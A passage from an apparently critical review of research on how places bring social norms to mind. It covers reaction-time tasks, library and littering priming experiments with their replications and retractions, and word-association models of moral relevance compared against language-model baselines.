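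The design can't show how fast a scene activates norms. Each picture stayed on the screen while the person judged all 14 actions, which took about 18 seconds at roughly 1.3 seconds each. By the middle of the series, someone had already looked at the library for several seconds and answered questions about it. The average would look much the same whether the local norms became active in the first fifth of a second or the first five seconds. To measure the speed, an experimenter would have to vary the time between the picture and the first action.

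It is also uncertain whether the picture activated norms or only actions. A picture of a library could make the word "studying" easier to read because people associate studying with libraries, whether or not they are thinking about norms. One could test this by using the same pictures and phrases but asking a question unrelated to norms, such as whether the action involves using one's hands. If people still answered faster for local actions, at least part of the advantage would come from the link between the place and the activity.

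Malle and colleagues' statistical model allows for some people being faster and some scenes being easier, but not for differences between individual phrases. The researchers also could not use every local norm as a nonlocal one, since it would have been silly to ask whether one should check out books in a public restroom. The nonlocal actions were therefore a more general selection, and some appeared with several of a person's four scenes. This repetition should have made them faster to read, so it cannot explain why people were slower to accept them as prescriptions. If anything, the true advantage of local prescriptions is larger than 243 milliseconds.

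Repetition may, however, help explain why people were slower with local prohibitions than with nonlocal ones. If they saw nonlocal prohibitions several times and local ones once, practice alone could have made them faster with the nonlocal ones. Malle and colleagues have no ready explanation for the reversal and suspect it is "a slight aberration". In their study with new scenes, people were equally slow to accept local and nonlocal prohibitions. It is safest to conclude only that local prohibitions have no speed advantage.

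### Why would prohibitions be harder to bring to mind?

Psychologists have often found that bad things affect people more strongly than good things of the same size, so one might have expected people to think of a scene's prohibitions first.

Malle and colleagues explain the actual result by suggesting that prescriptions and prohibitions guide people differently. In their account, a scene activates its prescriptions directly, whereas people retrieve a prohibition only once the action comes up, either because they are tempted or because an experimenter asks.

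This account fits the shorter lists, and it would explain why seeing the right scene didn't make people faster. It also fits the time people took to say "no", which averaged 1779 milliseconds for prohibitions and 1443 for prescriptions. Rejecting a prohibition means deciding that the action is fine, so the delay can't come simply from reaching an unfavourable verdict. People seem to be slower to answer questions about prohibitions, whether they say "yes" or "no".

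People may have been slower to answer about prohibitions simply because the questions were harder to understand. Someone asked "Are you not allowed to do this here?" might answer "no" to mean "no, you aren't". Malle and colleagues can largely rule out the word "not" as the cause, because people took only about 100 milliseconds longer with "not allowed" than with "forbidden", while local prohibitions took 435 milliseconds longer than local prescriptions. But "forbidden" is a negative idea even without a "not", and people may find it awkward to say "yes" to a ban, which rewording the question cannot fix.

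### Are prohibitions harder to recognise, or just more general?

Another possibility is that prohibitions apply more widely. "No littering" holds on the beach, on the jogging path and in the cave. A person who accepts it as a nonlocal prohibition is correct, and there is no reason to expect her to respond faster in the scene where other people happened to list it.

Malle and colleagues reply with a measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), from signal detection theory. It describes how well people tell two kinds of item apart, regardless of whether they tend to say "yes" to everything:

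d′ = z(share of local actions accepted) − z(share of nonlocal actions accepted)

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who accepts 84% of local actions and 50% of nonlocal ones has a d′ of about 1, and someone who accepts both equally often has a d′ of 0. Average d′ was 1.44 for prescriptions and 0.50 for prohibitions. Malle and colleagues infer that people have difficulty telling local and nonlocal prohibitions apart, and don't merely accept nonlocal ones because they apply more widely.

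That inference doesn't follow from d′ alone, because the formula counts every "yes" to a nonlocal action as an error. If "no littering" does apply in the cave, a person who correctly says so lowers her d′. General prohibitions would therefore produce a low d′ even in someone who knew the norms of every scene perfectly.

The acceptance rates allow a better test of this point. Applying the formula to the overall percentages gives a d′ of about 1.62 for prescriptions (1.64 − 0.03, subtracted before rounding) and 0.49 for prohibitions (0.95 − 0.47). The value for prescriptions is higher than the published 1.44, probably because Malle and colleagues averaged a separate score for each person. If generality were the only reason people accepted more nonlocal prohibitions than nonlocal prescriptions, setting both rates at 51% would remove its effect. The d′ for prohibitions would then rise to 0.93,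 still well below 1.62.

So generality explains roughly two-fifths of the gap. The rest arises because people rejected 17% of local prohibitions but only 5% of local prescriptions. That difference might reflect difficulty in recognising prohibitions, as Malle and colleagues think, but it might also reflect disagreement. On average, only 27% of people had listed each of the top ten prohibitions, so some local prohibitions may have been rules that only a few people believed in.

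### Evidence from outside the two tasks

*Social norms govern what behaviors come to mind* (2023) reports five main studies and several supplementary ones, with 5,488 participants in all. Participants said that norm-violating actions were far less likely to come to mind than acceptable ones, even when the violation would have satisfied a strong desire. In some studies, they called such actions "impossible".

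These findings support part of Malle and colleagues' explanation. If people rarely consider prohibited actions, they rarely need to retrieve the prohibitions. But something has to keep those actions out of mind. Prescriptions might do it by filling a person's attention with acceptable options. Or prohibitions might be active all along, as a filter that people don't notice and can't easily report. In that case, short lists of prohibitions would be poor evidence that a scene doesn't activate them.

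One of the 2023 studies slightly supports the filter. Introducing a norm against laptops in a university class reduced students' temptation to multitask and their actual multitasking over the term, while encouraging them to control themselves did not. This prohibition, tied to one setting, seems to have worked before temptation arose. But the study didn't measure how quickly the classroom brought the norm to mind, and students may have just become used to working without laptops.

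People may also work out prohibitions from general concerns instead of storing them scene by scene. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* describes three main concerns behind disapproval of everyday behaviour, including whether it is vulgar. Someone with a general objection to vulgarity can reject belching in a boardroom without a stored norm about boardrooms. Her responses would be slow because she would have to think about them, and low in specificity because they would be the same in many places. Retrieval from memory would also produce slow responses and low specificity.

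The choice of scenes could matter more for prohibitions than for prescriptions. Malle and colleagues concede that dangerous settings may activate more prohibitions and produce more agreement about them. A chemistry laboratory or an electricity substation would be a good place to test this. If people entering a substation think "don't touch anything" before anything they should do, then prohibitions are not inherently slow to come to mind, and how quickly they do depends on how likely people are to do the prohibited thing and how bad the consequences would be.

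### Other countries and graver norms

Everyone in the listing sample used an American online marketplace, and 82% were white. Cross-cultural research suggests that context also matters elsewhere, which makes this less of a concern. Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) reports that judgments of what is appropriate vary more between situations than between cultures. People all over the world consider listening to music on headphones inappropriate at a funeral but appropriate while walking down the street. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* gives singing in a library and sleeping in a restaurant as examples of behaviour that people in an earlier cross-cultural study widely considered inappropriate.

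Research of this kind also avoids a weakness of the listing task. *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* defines an everyday behaviour partly as one that people could in principle do almost anywhere, such as talking, eating, laughing or running. If ratings of such a behaviour differ between places, the reason cannot be that it is impossible in some of them. The ratings are good evidence that norms depend on context, and not only for Americans. They don't measure speed, so they can't show whether people in other countries would have the same advantage for local prescriptions or the same difficulty with prohibitions.

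The tasks cover few moral norms, and the balance between prescriptions and prohibitions may differ for more serious matters. *Beyond Trolleyology* discusses the possibility that prohibitions influence people's judgments about moral dilemmas more strongly than prescriptions do. That would not contradict Malle and colleagues, because a norm can be slow to come to mind and still outweigh other norms once it does. A visitor to a library may never think about the prohibition on hitting people, but she would still consider it more important than the norm about returning books.

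### From lists to links

Malle and colleagues say they have no direct evidence of how people organise norms in memory, apart from the correlation between position and agreement. In *Dos and Don'ts in Social Contexts*, a conference talk on the listing task, Chi (2021) mentions that prescriptions and prohibitions also differ in "structural organization". But Chi also co-wrote the 2021 paper, which does not report measuring links between norms.

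Neither task was designed to find links between norms. The recognition task tests the connection between a scene and a norm, so a memory like the box of index cards would give the same result. The order in which people listed norms could be more informative. If people typed "be quiet" immediately after "return books" more often than the popularity of both norms would predict, the first norm might have brought the second to mind. Malle and colleagues analyse how early each norm appears, but not which norm follows which.

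They also point out a danger in borrowing a network's structure from ordinary word meaning. Tables and chairs are strongly associated, so activating one should help activate the other. But people should eat at the table and sit on the chair, and someone whose norms simply followed the association might sit on the table and eat at the chair.

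## Priming and field experiments: does a place bring its norms to mind and change behaviour?

In both of Malle and colleagues' tasks, an experimenter asked people about norms, but nobody asks visitors to a library what they are supposed to do there. The theory therefore also needs evidence that a place brings its norms to mind unprompted, and that people behave differently as a result. Some psychologists have looked for this evidence in the laboratory by showing people a picture and then measuring something apparently unrelated. Others have changed a real place and recorded what passers-by did.

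### A library, a railway platform and a list of words

Aarts and Dijksterhuis (2003), in *The Silence of the Library*, proposed that people store a norm such as silence in libraries as an association between a place and a behaviour. They first surveyed 66 students to check that they treated silence as a norm. The extent to which students thought others expected them to be quiet best predicted how quiet they said they were in libraries. Their own attitude to silence and their number of visits added little to the prediction.

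In the first experiment, 50 students looked at a picture for 30 seconds. One group saw an empty railway platform and another saw the inside of a library, and both groups expected to visit the place in their picture afterwards. A third group saw the library but did not expect to visit it. Everyone then did a task that seemed to belong to a different study, deciding as fast as possible whether strings of letters were real words. Four of the words were about silence ("silent", "quiet", "still" and "whisper", in Dutch), and eight were unrelated to silence or to either place.

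| Group | Silence words | Control words |
|---|---|---|
| Platform, expecting a visit | 578 ms | 562 ms |
| Library, expecting no visit | 568 ms | 566 ms |
| Library, expecting a visit | 524 ms | 553 ms |

Students who expected to go to the library recognised the silence words 54 milliseconds faster than the platform group and 44 milliseconds faster than the other library group. Aarts and Dijksterhuis report no standardised effect sizes, but their test statistics imply differences of about 0.95 and 0.8 standard deviations if the groups were equal in size. These effects are large but very uncertain, because each group had only about 17 people. The second could plausibly be anything from 0.1 to 1.5 standard deviations. The students who expected a library visit were also 13 milliseconds faster than the other library group on the control words, so part of the 44-millisecond difference was general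 speed and 31 milliseconds were specific to the silence words.

The students saw no connection between the picture and the word task, so the effect was automatic in the sense of being unintended. But it was not necessarily fast, because they had looked at the picture of the library for half a minute before the first word appeared, long enough to think about the coming visit in some detail.

### Why the goal matters

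Aarts and Dijksterhuis had predicted that the picture of the library alone would not activate the norm of being quiet. On their account, a norm becomes active when the place is relevant to what a person is about to do. Someone who passes the library on the way to the cafeteria has no reason to lower her voice, so activating the norm would serve no purpose.

This is a problem for the simplest version of spreading activation. In the five-node example, "library" passes activation to "be quiet" whenever "library" is active, and it should be active in anyone studying a picture of a library. We could repair the model in two ways. The goal of visiting could be a further source of activation. If the picture gives "be quiet" 0.30 and the goal adds 0.20, the norm reaches 0.50 with the goal and 0.30 without it. Or the goal could act as a gate that multiplies the weight of the link, so that the norm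 receives 0.3 × 1 from the library when a visit is coming and 0.3 × 0 when it isn't.

The first version predicts a weaker effect without the goal, and the second predicts none. Aarts and Dijksterhuis reject the first because the picture alone did not speed up recognition. But they compared the library group that expected no visit with a platform group that did expect one, so the groups differed in both picture and goal. No group saw the platform without expecting to go there. Response times in the library group without a goal also varied a lot (standard deviation 79 milliseconds), so they could easily have missed a modest effect of the picture.

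If there is a gate, recognising a scene is not enough to activate its norms. One could keep context-first activation by counting a person's plans as part of the context. "A library I am about to enter" and "a library I am walking past" would then be different contexts with different norms. But that change limits what Malle and colleagues' experiments can show, because the roles they gave people in the listing task, or their direct questions about norms, could have opened the gate. The speed advantage for local prescriptions is therefore no evidence that a picture would activate them in someone who had no reason to care.

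The dependence on a goal does make it less likely that faster recognition came from an ordinary association between "library" and "quiet", which describes what libraries are like as well as how to behave in them. Such an association should also have worked for the group that expected no visit, and it apparently didn't. However, planning a visit might make all library-related words easier to recognise, including "book" and "shelf". The study can't rule this out because none of the control words had anything to do with libraries.

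### Conformity as a second condition

Aarts, Dijksterhuis and Custers (2003), in *Automatic Normative Behavior in Environments*, ran two more experiments with the library picture and the word task. In the first, they measured how strongly each person tended to conform to social norms. In the second, they primed conformity instead. In both, planning to visit the library made words for the normative behaviour easier to recognise only when the tendency to conform was active.

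The first of these results may arise simply because people who care about conforming learned the library norm more thoroughly and so have a stronger link in memory. The second result is more informative because priming conformity a few minutes before the task cannot change what someone learned as a child. It suggests that motivation affects whether a norm comes to mind, and not just whether a person then obeys it.

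Word priming normally occurs regardless of the reader's goals. For example, "lion" speeds up responses to "stripes" even if the reader doesn't expect to see a lion. If norms come to mind only for people who expect to enter a place and want to fit in there, then a model that treats norms as ordinary items in semantic memory leaves out the important role of goals. It would also mean that someone can know a library's norms well, stand in front of the building and not have them in mind.

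### Quieter voices and tidier tables

In their second experiment, Aarts and Dijksterhuis measured behaviour. They assigned 69 students to the same three groups and asked them to read ten short words aloud, supposedly to help design communication systems. A headset kept the microphone 10 centimetres from each student's mouth.

Students who expected to visit the library averaged 83.16 decibels, compared with 84.62 for the other library group and 84.48 for the platform group. These differences are about 0.7 standard deviations after adjusting for sex. In decibels, they are less than half the 3.2-decibel gap between men and women in the experiment. Mood and arousal did not explain the result, and the effect was no larger among students who had often been to the library in the past month than among those who had been once.

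The effect is surprising because the students were in a laboratory cubicle, where no library norm applied and an experimenter had asked them to speak. By the cafeteria argument, lowering one's voice there is as pointless as lowering it while walking past the library. If the effect is real, it looks less like following a norm than like an active idea influencing whatever a person is doing. That would count against a strict version of context specificity, because the norm would be guiding behaviour outside its context.

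The third experiment tested whether the strength of the association matters, this time using expensive restaurants and table manners. In a first session, students saw a picture for 400 milliseconds, then an action, and indicated as quickly as they could whether the action was the appropriate way to behave there. Four of the 80 trials paired the restaurant with words such as "well-mannered" and "tidy". Aarts and Dijksterhuis took a fast "yes" on these trials to mean a strong association. A month later, 42 of the students returned. Some saw a picture of the restaurant and others saw the railway platform, and all expected to visit the place in their picture. They then ate a crumbly biscuit at a clean table in front of a hidden camera.

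Two raters, who did not know which picture each student had seen, counted how often the students cleared away crumbs. Among the 40 who finished the task, those who had seen the restaurant cleared crumbs 1.79 times on average, and those who had seen the platform 0.60 times, a difference of roughly 0.8 standard deviations. In the restaurant group, students who had responded faster a month earlier cleared crumbs more often. The correlation between response time and clearing crumbs was −0.65 in that group and −0.10 in the platform group.

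This is the cleverest part of the study, because the measure of association came from a separate session and predicted behaviour only when the picture was relevant. But the correlation is based on only about 20 people, so its true value could be anywhere from about −0.3 to −0.85. Aarts and Dijksterhuis also write that access to the norm *mediated* the effect, meaning that the picture changed behaviour by making the norm easier to access. They did not measure access during the biscuit task, so they can only show that the effect was larger for some people than for others.

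All three experiments concern the link from a place to a behaviour, so they cannot show whether norms are connected in a network or stored separately, like index cards in a box.

### One piece of litter

Field experiments avoid the artificial setting of the laboratory. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) argued in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* that norms affect behaviour mainly when something draws attention to them. They distinguished the descriptive norm (what most people do) from the injunctive norm (what most people approve of). These correspond roughly to prevalence and normative demand, respectively.

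Their first study took place in a hospital parking garage, where 139 visitors returned to their cars and found a handbill under the windscreen wiper. The researchers had either cleaned the floor or covered it with litter. On the way to the car, each visitor saw an actor either walk past or drop a handbill on the floor. The garage had no bins, so anyone who didn't want to litter had to take the handbill away in the car.

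| Floor | Littered after the actor walked past | Littered after the actor dropped a handbill |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14% | 6% |
| Littered | 32% | 54% |

People littered more on a dirty floor, as other researchers had already found, but norms may not be the reason. People may simply imitate one another, or they may think that one more piece of paper does little harm in a place that is already a mess. The 6% littering rate among people who saw someone drop a handbill on a clean floor is harder to explain this way, because under either explanation, seeing this should make littering more likely. Cialdini and colleagues predicted that it would make littering less likely, because the falling handbill draws attention to how clean everyone else has kept the floor.

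But the fall from 14% to 6% compares seven people out of 50 with two out of 31, and it was far from significant. Cialdini and colleagues relied on the overall pattern, which they report as highly significant. Their comparison probably also picked up the large effect of the dirty floor. A standard test on the counts, which asks only whether the effect of the floor depended on what the actor did, gives a p-value of about 0.07. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect, and psychologists usually require less than 0.05.)

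In the second study, 358 visitors to an amusement park received a handbill and then turned onto a path that already had 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 handbills lying on it. 18% littered when the path was clean, 10% when it had one handbill, and about 40% when it had eight or more. The drop with one handbill was again in the predicted direction but again not significant on its own, since it amounted to about five people. Cialdini and colleagues attributed the lack of significance to the low littering rate on the clean path, which left little room for a decrease, and planned a larger study. In the mailroom experiment by Cialdini and colleagues, as Aarts and Dijksterhuis describe it, students littered least when the floor was spotless except for a half-eaten piece of watermelon.

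Bergquist, Blumenschein and colleagues (2021) tried to replicate the effect in two preregistered field experiments and added an online experiment, with 1,798 participants in total. People again littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, but a single piece of litter *increased* littering to about the level of a fully littered place. FORRT's *A focus theory of normative conduct*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed". That is fair as a count of findings but generous to the theory, because the finding that failed to replicate was the one that distinguished the theory from two other explanations, that people imitate others and that they think a little more litter does no harm.

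The plan for the online experiment, *Replication of Cialdini et al., 1990, Study 3* (Bergquist, Blumenschein and colleagues, 2022), describes showing people photographs of four settings, such as a parking garage and a supermarket, that were clean, littered or clean except for one item. People rated how much each setting made them think of five norms, including not littering, not stealing and not playing loud music. A single piece of litter brought the norm against littering to mind more than a clean floor did. Given the failure described above, Cialdini and colleagues may have been right that a single piece of litter makes people think of the norm, but wrong that people then follow it.

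The ratings came from people looking at photographs, not from the passers-by who littered, and asking about littering next to a picture of litter makes the expected answer obvious. Still, the ratings are a reason not to treat activation and compliance as the same thing. Bergquist and colleagues also report that the injunctive norm seemed to weaken as litter built up. A wrapper on the ground could remind people of the rule but also lead them to think that nobody enforces it.

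In other field experiments, litter also led to more littering, although the size of the effect varied. Sagebiel, Karok and colleagues, in *Clean environments as a social norm*, put either 25 cigarette butts or none around benches on a university campus and counted the new ones two hours later. They found a small effect. Dur and Vollaard (2015), in *The power of a bad example*, had the streets in a randomly chosen part of a residential area cleaned much less often for three months. Some residents began to clean up after themselves, but more of them littered, and both reactions continued for a while after the experiment. The dirty streets evidently affected people in opposite ways, which is hard to explain if a dirty street activates the same norm in everyone.

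### The Stapel papers

In the littering experiments, litter affects whether people litter, which is an effect within a single norm. Two papers claimed that effects also spread from one norm to others. Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who fabricated data, co-authored both. The University of Groningen (2012) reported that three investigating committees had established fraud in 55 of his publications.

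Lindenberg, Joly and Stapel (2011), in *The Norm-activating Power of Celebrity*, claimed that a celebrity's message against littering also strengthened other norms of cleanliness but did not affect unrelated norms. This result would have come close to showing directly that norms are linked. *Social Psychology Quarterly* retracted the paper after investigators found strong evidence of fraud in the data that Stapel had supplied. His co-authors did not know about it.

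The earlier paper, *Silence and Table Manners* (Joly, Stapel and Lindenberg, 2008), addressed the same question as the library study. It claimed that libraries and restaurants make norms seem more important when people plan to go there or see signs of other people, such as a glass of wine on a table, and that the effect extends to norms unrelated to the place. Funder (2014), in *PSPB Articles by Authors With Retracted Articles at PSPB or Other Journals*, examined unretracted papers by Stapel and two other researchers in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, where the 2008 paper appeared. Co-authors could vouch for the data in some cases, but in many, whether the work was legitimate remained unknown. Unless someone can vouch for the data in the 2008 paper, it should not count as evidence either, whether for the role of goals or for the spread of the effect between norms.

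### The replication of "professor" priming

The library study has no such problem, but there are doubts about the type of experiment it used. Aarts and Dijksterhuis based their prediction about voices on earlier findings that thinking about a group makes people behave like its members. In 1998, for example, Dijksterhuis and Ad van Knippenberg reported that students who had imagined being a professor scored 13 percentage points higher on trivia questions than students who had imagined being a soccer hooligan.

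O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated a version of this experiment in 40 laboratories, using a procedure that Dijksterhuis helped to develop. Students spent five minutes writing about themselves as a typical professor or hooligan and then answered 30 general-knowledge questions. In the 23 laboratories that recruited enough men and women, with 4,493 participants, the professor group scored 0.14 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval −0.71 to 1.00), or about one extra correct answer for every 24 people. Across all 40 laboratories, the professor group scored 0.02 points lower.

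One result gives some support to the effect. Nearly two-thirds of the students thought that the writing and the questions might be connected, but among the third who saw no connection and felt no influence, the professor group scored 2.32 points higher (0.79 to 3.86). O'Donnell and colleagues present this as exploratory, and the advantage shrank to 1.24 points, with an interval that included zero, when they used all 40 laboratories. Leaving out the suspicious students could also bias the comparison, because students gave their opinion about a connection after answering the questions. If a poor score made students who wrote about hooligans less likely to suspect a connection than those who wrote about professors, the selection would produce a difference without any priming.

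O'Donnell and colleagues did not test the library effect, so their result does not refute it. Raising trivia scores through priming is harder than getting people to speak softly, because thinking about professors cannot supply the answer to a question someone has never come across, whereas anyone can lower their voice a little. The library experiments also included a goal, which the professor experiment lacked.

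It does remove much of the reason for expecting the effect. It also shows that an experiment of this type can produce a 13-point difference where a much larger one finds almost none. The library study's groups were small enough to make this likely. An experiment needs about 64 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and Aarts and Dijksterhuis had between 17 and 23.

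The p-values from the main tests in the three experiments, about 0.04, 0.04 and 0.02, fit the same worry. If each experiment had had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, about three in four significant results should have been below 0.01, and three significant results would all be above it only about one time in fifty. The experiments were more probably too small to detect the effects reliably. Small experiments reach significance only when chance exaggerates the effect, so even if the voice and crumb effects are real, they are probably much smaller than the 0.7 and 0.8 standard deviations that the published results imply.

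### Recognising words and changing behaviour

These problems do not affect all the findings equally. The claim that a scene makes norm-related words easier to recognise has stronger support. It extends much older experiments in which people recognise "doctor" faster after seeing "nurse", and Aarts and colleagues found the effect again in two experiments after the original one. However, all three experiments come from overlapping teams, and the claim applies to people who expect to go to the place and want to conform. The claim is also only about recognising words. Someone who recognises "quiet" faster has the idea of quiet in mind, but may not be thinking that she ought to be quiet.

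For a scene to change behaviour, people must also go from having an action in mind to doing it. Aarts and Dijksterhuis defend this step with brain research in which activating the idea of an action, such as a gesture, involved the same region as performing it. They conclude that behaviour should follow if all else is equal. But all else is seldom equal, because people think of many actions that they don't carry out, and the lone piece of litter may be a case in which they think of a norm and break it anyway. For libraries and restaurants, the evidence that behaviour changes comes from how loudly 69 students spoke and how 40 students dealt with crumbs.

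## Word associations as a map of moral knowledge

The priming experiments tested only a few words about a few places, but word-association data cover thousands of words, because participants only have to write down what a cue word brings to mind. *Moral Association Graph* (Ramezani and Xu, 2024) uses these data to estimate how far people treat a concept, such as smoking or abortion, as a moral matter.

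### From responses to a moral score

The model uses data from the Small World of Words project. The English data cover more than 12,000 cues, such as "cigarette", with 100 people responding to each. Ramezani and Xu also used the project's data in Dutch and in the Spanish of Argentina and Uruguay.

In the resulting word-association network, a link runs from each cue to each response, and its weight is the number of people who gave that response. Moral information enters through a list of 1,705 words from the Moral Foundations Dictionary. Psychologists compiled this dictionary for a theory that traces moral judgment to five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The moral relevance of a cue is the share of its responses that are on the list:

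MAG(c) = Σ A(c, t) for responses t on the moral list ÷ Σ A(c, t) for all responses t

A(c, t) is the number of people who answered cue c with word t. Here are 100 invented responses to "smoking".

| Response | Number of people | On the moral list? |
|---|---|---|
| cigarette | 45 | no |
| lungs | 20 | no |
| unhealthy | 15 | yes, negative |
| addiction | 10 | yes, negative |
| bad | 5 | yes, negative |
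| health | 5 | yes, positive |

Thirty-five responses are on the list, so the moral relevance of "smoking" is 0.35. That number doesn't show whether people think well or badly of smoking. Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2026), in *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, therefore calculate a second score, moral polarity:

polarity = (P − N) / 2T + 1/2

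P and N are the numbers of positive and negative moral responses, and T is the total number of responses. For "smoking", the formula gives (5 − 30) / 200 + 0.5 = 0.375, a little below the neutral value of 0.5.

The five people who answered "health" probably meant that smoking damages it, but their answers count in favour of smoking because a link records only that two words are associated, not how. Polarity also combines the direction of a word's moral responses with their number. A word with ten moral responses out of 100, all negative, would score 0.45, which is closer to neutral than "smoking", even though "smoking" had some responses that counted as positive.

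In both scores, moral information passes along a single link, from the listed words to the cue, so neither score requires a network, despite the model's name. A table of each word's responses would give the same results. However well the scores predict moral judgments, they can't show that people store moral knowledge as a network.

Ramezani and Xu do use a network in a separate procedure, which looks for the reasons people moralise something. It links two responses to the same cue whenever one person gave both, then spreads moral information from the listed words and picks the 25 words that end up with the most. For "cigarette", these include "cancer", "unhealthy" and "stink". There is no agreed set of correct reasons, so Ramezani and Xu compared the words with keywords suggested by the language model GPT-4. Only 15% of their model's keywords matched, compared with 4% for a simpler method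 that picked words with similar meanings.

### Three tests against the language models of the time

Ramezani and Xu compared their model with several others. One used the same association data but replaced the moral list with a list of 626 emotion words. Word2Vec, from 2013, represents each word as a list of numbers learned from text, so that words used in similar ways have similar numbers. BERT, from 2018, represents words or sentences in context. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from 2022 and 2023, generate text and can answer questions about morality directly. The results therefore don't show how well counting associations would do against the models of 2026.

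Ramezani and Xu first tested their model on moral norms, using keywords from the ethical questions in the World Values Survey and answers given between 2005 and 2022 in the United States, the Netherlands, Argentina and Uruguay. In English, Dutch and Spanish, the model's scores correlated more closely with the answers than those of every other model tested except GPT-4. It did worst in Spanish, for which they had machine-translated the moral list.

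The researchers converted the survey answers to a scale from 0 (not a moral issue) to 1 (highly moral), ignoring whether people approved or disapproved. If they averaged the answers before removing that distinction, an issue that divided a country evenly would have scored close to 0, as though nobody there considered it a moral issue. The survey also covers only a short list of ethical issues, so a few words could change the correlations considerably.

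The second test compared each model's scores for individual concepts with the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, which gives the probability that each of 3,270 words appears in news text expressing each of the five concerns. The probabilities come from 2,995 news articles whose moral content people had marked. The table shows how closely each model's scores correlated with these probabilities.

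| Concern | Association model | Word2Vec | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Authority | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Loyalty | 0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 |
| Sanctity | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

The association model had the highest correlation for each of the five concerns, but all the correlations are weak and its lead on care is negligible. The conference paper by Ramezani and Xu also includes a result for all five concerns pooled, which the journal version omits. In that pooled result, the association model scored 0.199 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.20, so the association model no longer had an advantage.

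The third test was whether the models could distinguish moral from non-moral tweets, Reddit posts and rules of thumb about everyday life. One such rule is that it is kind to sacrifice one's well-being for a sick person. The table again shows correlations with human labels.

| Model | Reddit posts | Tweets | Rules of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Association model | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
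| GPT-4 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| BERT | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Emotion associations | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The model's clear lead over emotion associations suggests that it detects more than whether a text is emotional. Its lead over GPT-4 is less impressive than it looks, because Word2Vec, which is a decade older, also beat GPT-4. Ramezani and Xu describe scoring each word of a text separately and averaging the scores, so GPT-4 was apparently not given whole sentences.

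### Averaging leaves out the context

The association model also handles context by averaging, so it can't represent a norm that depends on place. Suppose that "shout" has a moral relevance of 0.10, "whisper" 0.02, "library" 0.02 and "stadium" 0.04 (all invented). Shouting then scores 0.06 in a library and 0.07 in a stadium, while whispering scores 0.02 in the library and 0.03 in the stadium. Moving to the stadium adds 0.01 to both scores, but the norms for the two actions change in different ways. Shouting goes from forbidden to welcome, while whispering goes from required to optional. No choice of word scores can fix this, because in an average the place contributes the same amount whatever the action.

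In *Contextualized moral inference*, an earlier paper on this problem, Xie, Hirst and Xu (2020) tried to predict how people classify short descriptions of behaviour. They used three sets of descriptions. One contained 500 descriptions of good and bad behaviour in ten categories, such as loyal and disloyal. The other two contained 132 written violations and 69 descriptions of film clips, each in five categories. They represented each description in several ways and trained four standard classifiers on each representation. The table gives the four classifiers' average accuracy for three of the representations.

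| Descriptions | Whole sentence | Average of all words | Main verb only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 behaviours | 48% | 13% | 30% |
| 132 violations | 58% | 29% | 46% |
| 69 film clips | 45% | 35% | 42% |

The whole-sentence method used a version of BERT, while the other two used an older kind of word representation, so part of its advantage may come from a better language model. The comparison between the other two is fairer, and using the main verb alone worked better on every set than averaging all the words. This suggests that averaging discards useful information about who did what.

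Xie and colleagues put random chance at 10% for all three sets, but guessing among five categories would be right 20% of the time. The accuracy to beat is probably higher still for the film clips. Several quite different representations gave the same accuracy there, 37.95%, which suggests that some classifiers chose the largest category every time. If so, an average of 45% on 69 descriptions is a modest success.

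Reading the whole sentence did not solve the problem of context either. The best classifier labelled "Not offering service to someone who isn't dressed up to par" as charitable, apparently because it failed to process the "not". The study also did not test whether a norm changes with the place. One description has a man taking drugs on a bus, but no matching description sets the same act somewhere else.

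### Does spreading moral information further help?

Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Moral Values in Western English-speaking societies and LLMs with Word Associations*, made fuller use of the network. They gave 626 words a starting score of 1 for a virtue, −1 for a vice or 0 for neither, separately for each of the five concerns. Then they repeatedly updated every word's score:

new score = α × neighbours' scores + (1 − α) × starting score

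Stronger links count for more, and a scaling step stops words with many links from dominating. The value of α, between 0 and 1, controls how far moral information spreads. With this rule, "mother" can influence "life" through "birth", much as activation reached "take calls outside" through "be quiet" in the library example.

On the extended dictionary, spreading raised the correlation from 0.29 to 0.47 for care, from 0.25 to 0.39 for sanctity, from 0.23 to 0.29 for fairness and from 0.21 to 0.26 for loyalty. For authority, it fell from 0.30 to 0.19. (Xiang and colleagues print the earlier model's figures for loyalty and authority the wrong way round. The comparison here uses the original ones.)

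The comparison may not be entirely fair. Xiang and colleagues chose α by testing it on other words from the same dictionary, whereas counting responses has no such setting. They also describe the dictionary's scores as running from vice to virtue, while Ramezani and Xu used probabilities that don't distinguish the two, so the studies may have correlated their results with different scores.

If the improvement is real, indirect links contain moral information that a count of direct responses misses. The original model could not show this much about networks, but the evidence is about pooled data. The English responses come from about 90,000 people, and the person who linked "mother" to "birth" need not be the one who linked "birth" to "life". *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) describes such networks as, in some contexts, a "rough approximation" of how the mind organises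 words. The nodes here are also words, so even a perfect map would not show whether people link one norm to another.

### Why do free associations predict moral judgments but not norms?

When Malle and colleagues asked people what a picture of a restaurant brought to mind, the answers had almost nothing in common with the norms that other people listed for the same picture. Yet Ramezani and Xu predict moral judgments from free associations, which is puzzling if associations contain so few norms.

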